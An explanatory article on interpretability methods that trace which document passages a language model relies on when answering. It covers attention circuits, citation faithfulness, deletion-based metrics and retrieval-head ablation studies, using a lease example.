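# How interpretability methods trace the evidence a language model uses when it answers questions about a document

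## How a language model answers from a document

In document question answering, a language model answers a question from a text supplied in its input. A user pastes in a contract, a medical record or a batch of search results, adds a question, and gets back a few sentences, often with a citation. The text can be very long. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) come to about 500 pages, and several current Claude models accept a million tokens. With a text that long, a reader who checks the answer at all will probably read only the cited passage, which helps only to the extent that the passage influenced the answer.

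A language model's answer doesn't reliably show which passages of the document the model used. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have therefore built methods to reconstruct the *evidence path*. This path consists of the passages that caused the answer, the order in which the model used them, and the route their information took through the network.

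### A lease with three relevant sentences

Suppose a residential lease contains, among many other clauses, these three:

- **D**, in section 1: "Arrears" means rent unpaid for more than 30 days.
- **N**, in section 4: The notice period is 60 days.
- **X**, in section 9: The landlord may give a tenant in arrears 14 days' notice.

Suppose a tenant's rent has been unpaid for 45 days, and the model is asked how much notice the landlord must give. The answer is 14 days. The supporting path runs from D, under which this tenant is in arrears, to X, which sets the notice for tenants in arrears. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires combining two pieces of evidence. A model might mistakenly answer from N, which contains the word "notice" and a number of days, and is correct for a tenant who pays on time.

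A model can correctly answer "14 days" without following the path. In everyday use "arrears" means late rent, so a model could go from the question straight to X without using D. This shortcut gives the right answer when the rent is 45 days late but the wrong one when it is 20 days late, because the tenant is then not in arrears as the lease defines it and the notice is 60 days. A reader who checks the wrong answer of "14 days" against X alone will think it is correct.

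### From tokens to the next word

Most large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version component by component. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately.

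Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which later layers receive information from earlier ones.

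After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so even an answer as short as "14 days" takes more than one pass.

In this design, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Hidden states in section 9 of the lease may therefore contain information from section 1, but not the other way round. If the question comes after the lease, no hidden state within the lease can reflect the 45 days in the question, so the model has to compare them with D's 30 days at the question or later.

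Because every block adds to the same sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the final logits into separate contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. This gives each component's direct effect on the answer. It leaves out indirect effects, which arise because a head's output also changes the input to every later layer. For an answer that joins two passages, the indirect effect may well be larger.

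### Where a head reads and what it writes

An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each token, a head gathers information from that token and earlier ones and adds a transformed version of it to the current hidden state. Researchers call these steps "reading" and "writing", though both are only arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues showed that this arithmetic has two separable parts.

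The query-key circuit, or QK circuit, settles where the head reads. Write x(t) for the hidden state of the token now being processed and x(j) for that of a token j at or before it. The head computes a match score

s(t, j) = x(t) · W_QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d

where W_QK is a matrix learned in training and d is the size of the head's internal vectors. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

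a(t, j) = exp s(t, j) / Σᵢ exp s(t, i)

The sum runs over all tokens up to t, so the weights add up to one. If only three tokens were available, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention weight is a share, in other words, and it can fall merely because some other token matches better. (Not every model lets a head read everything. The one in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) takes up to four million tokens and uses sparse attention, in which the sum covers only a selection of them.)

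The output-value circuit, or OV circuit, settles what the head writes. It multiplies the hidden state at j by a second learned matrix, W_OV, and the attention weight scales the result. The head's output at t from the single source position j is

o(t, j) = a(t, j) · x(j) · W_OV

and its whole output is the sum of o(t, j) over all j. Both formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the hidden states beforehand.

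A head can therefore attend heavily to a word and still write nothing that helps produce the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the model must get the answer, "Yuki", from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. Two heads read from the words "Eiffel Tower". The first gives them an attention weight of 0.30 but barely changes the logit of "Yuki", while the second gives them only 0.08 and raises that logit by 1.3, so ranking the heads by attention weight picks the wrong one. In the lease, a head could similarly attend heavily to the "60" in N and write nothing that favours 60 as the answer.

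Attention weights are still easier to inspect than the values a head moves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) explains that one can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, whereas a value is a dense vector whose coordinates may not correspond to anything a person could name.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the split on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and they reported much less success in understanding feed-forward blocks. The algebra for a single head also applies to large models, but the meaning of x(j) changes with depth. In the first layer, it represents little besides token j. Twenty layers later, it also contains information that earlier heads have moved to that position, so a head that reads from the word "arrears" in section 9 may be collecting the definition from section 1.

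Cai and Cai (2026) observed this in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*. They had a model process a history in which one entry stated that register S was online and a later entry stated only that register M mirrors S. They then withheld the stored internal states of the first entry, kept those of the second, and asked about M. To see whether the missing entry still mattered, they flipped its value and ran the test again. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the flip changed the answer in 99 scorable cases, each time to match the missing value. The effect held for two-way states such as online or offline, but it depended heavily on the wording of the second entry, and the model never recovered a three-digit number exactly. It is hard to say whether a threshold like "more than 30 days" would carry over in the same way.

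If the model attached D's content to X while processing section 9, the last token might attend only to section 9 when the model later produces "14". Someone tracing the answer through that token's attention weights would then miss D, although the answer depended on it.

### Support, cause and citation

*Supporting evidence* is text that would justify the answer to a reader, whether or not the model used it. In the lease example, this is D and X, which anyone can identify by reading the lease, without knowing anything about the model. Which text caused the answer depends on the model's computation. The model generates its citations the same way it generates any other words, and the text it cites may match the supporting text, the causal text, both or neither.

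Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, supplied the usual terms for two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds sources that led the model to produce it. Their contributive sources were training documents, and they argued that some uses need both kinds of attribution. For example, a drafted legal document should comply with local law, and its author should also know which earlier documents it borrows from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the distinction to text in the prompt. They gave the example of a model that misreads a fact and generates a false statement, which a particular sentence caused but nothing supports.

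Here are four invented ways in which a model might handle the lease question:

| What the model did | Answer | Supporting text | Causal text | Cited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the definition, then the exception | 14 days | D, X | D, X | D, X |
| Took "arrears" in its everyday sense | 14 days | D, X | X | X |
| Produced a familiar figure from memory | 14 days | D, X | none | X |
| Mistook D's threshold for the notice period | 30 days | none | D | D |

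The user sees only the answer and the citation, so they cannot tell whether the model used the everyday meaning of "arrears" or took the figure from memory.

We can test whether D helped cause the answer by redefining arrears as rent unpaid for more than 90 days. If it did, the answer should change from "14 days" to "60 days". In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They note that after an edit, the model may make the same statement by drawing on another document or its memory. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the original passage had no effect.

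Their definition pairs one statement with one document, which fits a two-hop question poorly. X alone does not justify 14 days for this tenant, and D does not mention notice, so the answer needs both. Citations seem to go wrong when an answer depends on two documents together. Cai and Cai examined 418 cited answers that Qwen3-8B gave to multi-hop questions and found that the bridge passage, the equivalent of D, was necessary on 76% of items but cited on 30%. The result comes from one small model, but the same omission would hurt the landlord.

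Automatic citation checkers usually test whether the cited text implies the claim. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a source can pass this test even if it didn't cause the model to make the claim. They examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question, and could run in parallel with the process that produced the answer.

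How often this matters depends on the model and the material. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that the larger models they tested attached citations to claims from memory about as readily as to claims from the supplied passages. A model is most likely to have memorised public facts of this sort. It has less memorised material to draw on for a private lease, although it could still produce a figure from general expectations about what leases contain.

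According to Abbas and colleagues, this matters in practice because a passage that agrees with a claim but did not produce it does little to confirm it. A landlord who looks up X learns that it mentions 14 days, but not whether the model applied the definition of arrears or would have given a different number if X had contained one. She may be fine with this tenant, but she has no grounds for trusting the model's next answer.

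### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what caused the model's output and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge mistakes it for the model's reasoning and acts on it, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case.

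People also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge, they point out, would not need the explanation. In the lease example, "D, then X" is what any competent lawyer would write, so it seems plausible before anyone has examined the model. A tracing method that returns it may have recovered the lawyer's reasoning rather than the model's.

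Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be faithful on every input. An explanation leaves out part of the computation it simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be good enough for questions that copy a figure from one clause, but of little use when the answer needs a definition from eight sections earlier.

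## How a traced path is checked

A tracing method usually gives every passage a score, and the highest-scoring passages are its proposed path. To check the path, researchers can compare it with passages that human annotators marked as evidence, which shows whether the method found the supporting evidence. They can also change the document and measure what happens to the answer, which shows whether the method found text that caused the answer. Some papers report both checks. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, measures how much of the annotated evidence falls within the top 10% of tokens, then masks the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps and rescores the same response after each step.

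### Agreement with human annotators

Suppose a lease has 200 clauses, an annotator marks D and X as the evidence, and a method ranks X first and D eleventh. Three common metrics give quite different impressions of this result:

- *Hit@k* is 1 if at least one annotated passage is among the top k, and 0 otherwise. Here Hit@5 is 1.
- *Recall@k* is the share of annotated passages among the top k. Here Recall@5 is 1/2.
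- *AUROC* is the share of pairs, each made up of one annotated and one unannotated passage, in which the annotated passage scores higher. Here that is 387 of 396 pairs, or 0.98.

Hit@k is a poor fit for two-hop questions because it gives full marks to a method that finds only one of the two clauses needed. AUROC overstates how well methods do on long documents, where most clauses are easy to reject. A landlord who reads down this ranking until she has both clauses will also read nine irrelevant ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, instead used the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalizes irrelevant clauses ranked above relevant ones more heavily.

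DeYoung and colleagues point out that annotators often mark enough text to justify an answer without marking every passage that supports it, so a method can lose points for finding a valid passage that the annotator skipped. Annotators also disagree with one another. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, their agreement averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

A correct trace can score poorly even when the annotations are perfect. Suppose the annotations list X and D, but the model took "arrears" in its everyday sense and used only X. A method that correctly returns only X gets a recall of 0.5, while one that wrongly adds D gets 1.

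*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether overlap with human-marked words correlates with success in an intervention test. Three models each judged about 400 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. The sample could have missed a weak correlation, but agreement with annotators was not a usable substitute for the intervention.

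### Deleting the evidence, or keeping only the evidence

Write p(A | C) for the probability that the model gives its original answer A when it receives the document C, and let E be the top-ranked passages. *ERASER* uses two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(A | C) − p(A | C without E)

sufficiency = p(A | C) − p(A | E alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer needs E, so a high value is good. Sufficiency tests whether E is enough, so a low value is good, despite the name. Here are some invented probabilities for the lease question:

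| Text the model receives | Probability of "14 days" |
|---|---|
| The whole lease | 0.80 |
| The lease without D and X | 0.04 |
| The lease without N and X | 0.05 |
| Only D and X | 0.76 |
| Only N and X | 0.50 |

A method that returns D and X gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. A method that returns N and X gets 0.75. The scores are close because removing X is enough to make the model lose the answer, regardless of what else is removed. Sufficiency separates the two methods much better, with scores of 0.04 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

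Cohen-Wang and colleagues take logarithms and call the result the top-k log-probability drop:

drop = log p(A | C) − log p(A | C without E)

With natural logarithms, that gives 3.0 for D and X and 2.8 for N and X.

Necessity and sufficiency also come apart when a document repeats itself, because the model can do without a passage that another one restates. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure both properties by accuracy over many questions:

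utility = (accuracy with E alone − accuracy with no document) / G

removal impact = (accuracy with C − accuracy with C without E) / G

where G is the accuracy with the full document minus the accuracy with none. On Llama 3 8B, the top passage chosen by a method called TokenShapley had a utility of 0.46 but a removal impact of only 0.06. It recovered nearly half of what the document contributed, yet the model could do almost as well without it. In a two-hop question the reverse can happen, since one passage may be indispensable and still not enough.

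All these scores depend on how many passages E contains. A *deletion curve* avoids choosing one number by removing passages in rank order and plotting the answer's probability after each step. An *insertion curve* starts with no passages and adds them in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, roughly

area = (1/m) Σᵢ p(A | text after step i)

for m steps. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. Some papers plot how often the model's prediction changes instead of the answer's probability, which reverses both directions.

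The *linear datamodelling score* tests the whole set of scores, including the low ones. Researchers delete random groups of passages and, for each deletion, add up the scores of the passages that remain. They then compare these sums with the answer's measured probabilities:

LDS = rank correlation (summed scores, measured probabilities)

If a method scores X at 5, D at 2 and N at −1, adding the scores predicts 7 when D and X remain and 4 when N and X remain. These predictions are in the same order as the table's values, 0.76 and 0.50. But adding scores gives D the same weight with or without X, although a definition of "arrears" is useful only if another clause mentions arrears. A method could therefore get a high LDS without capturing how the two passages combine.

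### Text with holes in it

If someone deletes section 9 from the lease, the numbering jumps from 8 to 10. If they delete scattered words, the remaining sentences are ungrammatical. The model saw little text like this in training, so a fall in the answer's probability may come from the odd input as well as from the missing evidence.

A familiar complaint about measuring words' importance by removing them is that this gives the model inputs unlike its training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought the complaint needed a stronger argument, because removing the words really does change a given trained model's prediction. They object that readers expect the resulting score to reflect what the model learned from data, but it also depends on arbitrary factors. They imagine a model trained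 to classify single words, whose explanations come from replacing each word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model has learned nothing about the symbol, so its prediction for it depends largely on factors such as the model's random starting weights. Every importance score compares the prediction for the real word with this arbitrary one.

Their remedy is to train the model on extra copies of its inputs with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six text-classification datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. However, someone checking a commercial model usually can't retrain it, and retraining would produce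 a different model from the one that gave the answer.

A model can also score better on a test that removes text by treating incomplete inputs differently from whole ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when text is missing and adjusts the prediction to suit the test. On a dataset of articles about medical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen explanations from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's score on the task.

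Another option is to replace the removed words instead of leaving gaps. Basu and Chakraborty substituted words from other examples and compared the results with plain deletion. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, words picked by attention beat random words 86% of the time under deletion but only 43% under replacement. On long film reviews, they beat random words 71% of the time under deletion and 92% under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. Deleting whole clauses probably does less damage than deleting words, because the remaining text is still grammatical, but it can leave cross-references to deleted text.

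### Random controls and equal amounts

The comprehensiveness of 0.76 in the lease example means little without a control. If deleting two random clauses of the same length lowered the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, most of that 0.76 could come from the general effect of removing text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 deletion experiments on English text, the explanation did worse than random words more often than it did better.

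They also ran 120 tests on steps of written reasoning and compared the results with those from raw *ERASER* scores. The two disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, nearly always because the raw score was good and the controlled one was not. In one case, on commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95, but the explanation beat only 19% of the random selections. Explanations sometimes do well against random controls. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), an attribution ranking beat random orderings on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion.

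Methods also differ in how much text they remove. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this flaw in two existing tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which treat scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and Soft-NC removes each token with that probability. Both replace the vectors of removed tokens with zeros. Let Δ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and Δ₀ the same distance when every token is zero. Then

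Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ / Δ₀

Under Soft-NS, a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more text, and that alone improves its result. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, higher than attention (0.052) and all five other established methods in the comparison.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average equals a fixed target π:

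(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeated the tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under each curve. These were the winners by average score, next to the winners on ordinary deletion and insertion curves:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC, equal amounts | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |
| Soft-NS, equal amounts | DeepLIFT | Input×Gradient and Saliency |
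| Deletion curve | Value Zeroing | Attention |
| Insertion curve | DeepLIFT | Saliency |

So the ranking depends on the metric. DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and Saliency use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token, while Value Zeroing blanks a token's representation and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Its lead on Llama comes entirely from one of the five datasets, and without that dataset Value Zeroing and attention score higher. Its lead over DeepLIFT on Mistral is narrow, at 0.520 to 0.517.

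Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. This is more worrying for evidence tracing, because two clauses out of 200 are far below that level. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether the models needed the surrounding text or the methods had ranked the top tokens in the wrong order.

### Cases where the source is known

Many faithfulness metrics disagree, so it would help to know which to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed judging a metric by its *diagnosticity*, the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs in which researchers already know which explanation is more faithful.

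Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, wrote questions for which they knew the source of the model's answer. They first asked a model a question without a document, then supplied a passage that contradicted its answer. For example, a model may answer that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, and the passage puts them in Ankara. An answer of "Ankara" must then come from the passage, and an answer of "Newport" from memory. Adding a second passage that names Calgary lets them test whether a method identifies the right passage. Other versions use irrelevant passages that contain a plausible wrong answer.

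The researchers tested four methods on five models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation masks one token at a time and records the fall in the answer's logit. Integrated gradients adds up the logit's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. The attention method uses the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. MechLight, their own method, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival, and uses that head's attention weights.

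One measure is the share of uncertainty about the source that the top five scores remove. Another is *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the answer token in the document.

MechLight did best overall, though the ranking again depended on the measure. With two conflicting passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. With a single conflicting passage, feature ablation removed more uncertainty than MechLight (19.8% to 16.5%) but was much worse at finding the exact answer token, with a median reciprocal rank of 0.175 against 0.345. Integrated gradients came close to MechLight at finding the token (0.310), but both it and attention removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about the source.

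Sun and colleagues also ran ordinary deletion tests, which would have led them to choose a different method. For Qwen2.5-7B on their Fakepedia dataset, with one conflicting passage, attention scored highest on comprehensiveness and MechLight scored lowest. For Pythia-6.9B, attention scored lowest. A good deletion score therefore did not guarantee that a method could tell where the answer came from.

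All four methods did worse on longer passages, though even these were only about a paragraph each. When there were two such passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients leaned towards the later one, while attention and MechLight leaned towards the earlier one. MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance, which a landlord asking an ordinary question would not have.

The framework covers only answers with one dominant source, so it can't check a path that runs from D to X. Sun and colleagues suggest extending it to sets of passages, but researchers would first need questions where they know which passages the model combined.

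## Attention heads that fetch text from the document

In a needle test, researchers insert a short invented statement (the needle) into a long text about other things and ask a question that only the needle answers, so they know which passage a correct answer came from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to look for the attention heads that carry the answer from the document to the output. They found a small set in every model they examined and named them *retrieval heads*. When they disabled those heads, the models could no longer find the needle.

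### Scoring heads by what they copy

Wu and colleagues recorded where each head attended while the model wrote its answer. A head got credit for a generated token if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was the same as the one being generated. Its score for the test was then

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They also checked by hand that the models couldn't answer from memory. They counted any head with an average of at least 0.1 as a retrieval head.

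Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model passed, and 45% to 73% never copied anything from the needle. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of versions trained further from it, so later training mostly leaves these heads in place. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which makes a list of heads from one family useless for another.

The score counts only literal copying. In the lease example, a head that attends to "14" in X while the model writes "14" gets full credit for that token. A head that brings in the 30-day threshold from D gets none, however much the answer depends on it, because the number 30 doesn't appear in the answer.

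### Switching heads off

Researchers usually disable a head by setting its output to zero, so it adds nothing to the hidden state while the rest of the model runs normally. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, roughly 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

Disabling more retrieval heads made the answers progressively worse. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but not the park. With more disabled, it fluently recommended something else, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Models also made mistakes with every head intact. In some of these cases the retrieval heads were active but attended to an irrelevant sentence, much as they might copy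 "60" from N in the lease, so an active retrieval head doesn't guarantee that the model has found the right passage.

The effect extends to more ordinary documents. On questions about recent news articles, Wu and colleagues report that disabling retrieval heads cut the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%, while disabling other heads made no significant difference. (The heads also matter when a model writes out its reasoning, as both Wu and colleagues and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found.)

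Two groups have since repeated the experiment on newer models. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character passphrase in public-domain books. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, used a mixture of retrieval and question-answering tasks over 32,000 tokens of text. All scores here are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source | Model | Heads disabled | Score before | Retrieval heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
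|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram | OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayram | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

In the last row, disabling 64 random heads lowers Llama's score considerably, so only the difference between 0.07 and 0.48 can be attributed to retrieval heads in particular.

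*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) turns the same intervention into a training method. Ma and Okazaki had a model answer each prompt twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and trained it to prefer the normal answer. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average on a long-context benchmark rose from 46.4 to 48.7. When they disabled random non-retrieval heads for the second answer instead, the average rose only to 47.2. Qwen3-8B gained less, and at the same input length, disabling random heads worked slightly better (45.9 against 45.6). Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads.

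### Matching words and following a chain

Ma and colleagues also found that these heads locate their target largely by matching words. They studied the 16 heads that attended most strongly from the question's tokens to the answer. When a word in the question also appears in the document, the chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B give 9.0% of the attention from the question's word to the position just after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen heads attend to the matching word itself.

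This works badly when the evidence is a chain of linked statements. One task has five, and only the first contains the value mentioned in the question. Ma and colleagues used the heads to pick 2,048 tokens for the model to reread, and the selection never included all five statements. When they added the missing statements, Llama's score on 128,000-token texts rose from 35.8 to 98.8 out of 100. So the model could combine the statements, but a lookup based on the question's words didn't find them all.

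The lease question, by contrast, mentions unpaid rent, a landlord and notice, so it shares words with clauses D, N and X. Word matching would direct a head's attention to all three and do little to favor X over N.

### Scoring heads by what they write

An attention weight shows only where a head reads, so a better detector would also measure what the head writes. Gema and colleagues' Logit-Contribution Scoring does this by calculating how much each head's output contributes to the answer's logit.

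The first step uses the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. This matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If u is the vector for the correct answer token, then what the head reads from position j adds directly to that token's logit

c(t, j) = o(t, j) · u = a(t, j) · (x(j) · W_OV · u)

The right-hand side multiplies the attention weight by how strongly the copied information points towards the answer. The product is close to zero for a head with a large attention weight but an irrelevant output. This is how the method picks the right head in the Eiffel Tower example, even though that head has the smaller attention weight.

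The second step compares the needle with the rest of the text, because some heads raise the answer's logit wherever they read. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens,

needle part = Σ c(t, j) over the needle

background part = n / (N − n) · Σ c(t, j) over everything else

The head's score is the needle part minus the background part, averaged over the answer tokens in trials that the model got right. The background part is scaled to the needle's length, because the background's total contribution would otherwise outweigh the needle's. Gema and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers, in which a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. The background contributes 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.47 on this trial.

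They tested the method on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark in which the model has to understand what the needle means because the question may share no words with it. To disable a head, they replaced its query (the vector that determines what the head looks for) with an average one, so that its attention no longer depended on the question and spread roughly evenly over the text. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the correct answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials:

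| How the 50 disabled heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Same needle contrast, attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Copying score, ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Copying score, NoLiMa needles | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were disabled. The copying score does badly on NoLiMa because the model rarely generates the token a head attends to. The best head's copying score was 0.97 on ordinary needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa's.

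The third row of the table shows a control that keeps the needle contrast but replaces c(t, j) with the plain attention weight. The control does far better than the copying score, so on this model the contrast accounts for about as much of the improvement as measuring what heads write. The control and the full method did about equally well on two of the other five models, and on Gemma-3-27B the control did better. Disabling the 20 heads it chose in that model left ROUGE-L at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the 20 chosen by the full method.

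Gema and colleagues tried to explain the exception. Their formula doesn't account for how later layers can amplify, cancel or transform what a head writes, so they added a learned linear correction for those layers. The correction closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads but made the choice of the first few heads worse, so the exception remains unexplained.

In models that process images, too, the heads that attend most to the relevant input only partly overlap with the heads whose output best identifies it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four such models several images and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by their attention to the right image, then ranked them again by whether a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads. Disabling these shared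 heads affected the answers most consistently.

### Is the test circular?

The method selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them is bound to lower it. This could happen even if the heads had nothing to do with retrieval.

As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed close to normal. They say these heads also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from text outside the needle. The control is imperfect because a head can also get a negative score when what it reads in the needle lowers the answer's logit, and we wouldn't expect disabling such a head to hurt performance.

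Performance on other tasks is better evidence. With the selected heads disabled, the models could still name the country a city belongs to, answer popular trivia questions and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. Disabling the heads also lowered accuracy on long-context benchmarks that were not used to select them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model follows an object as people carry it from place to place.

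The transfer was less uniform in other models. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling these heads hurt performance the most in six of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, heads chosen by the copying score mattered more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because multi-hop questions also need some literal copying. A drop in performance on MuSiQue doesn't show that the heads join two facts, because a model that can't fetch either fact will fail in the same way.

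### Heads that change from token to token

These scores are all averages over many tests, so they give each model a fixed list of heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead checked which heads were copying from the needle at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads were active at each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. The active set also changed quickly. The overlap between one token's set and the next, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.28.

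Lin and colleagues then compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best. The average overlap was 0.35, or roughly 8 or 9 shared heads. With a list of 100 it fell to 0.12, which means that nearly all the active heads were on the longer list. If 13 heads are active, the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13 even when the list includes all of them. This contradicts their conclusion that even a broad fixed list misses most of the active heads. Llama seems to use a different dozen or so heads each time, mostly from a pool of about a hundred.

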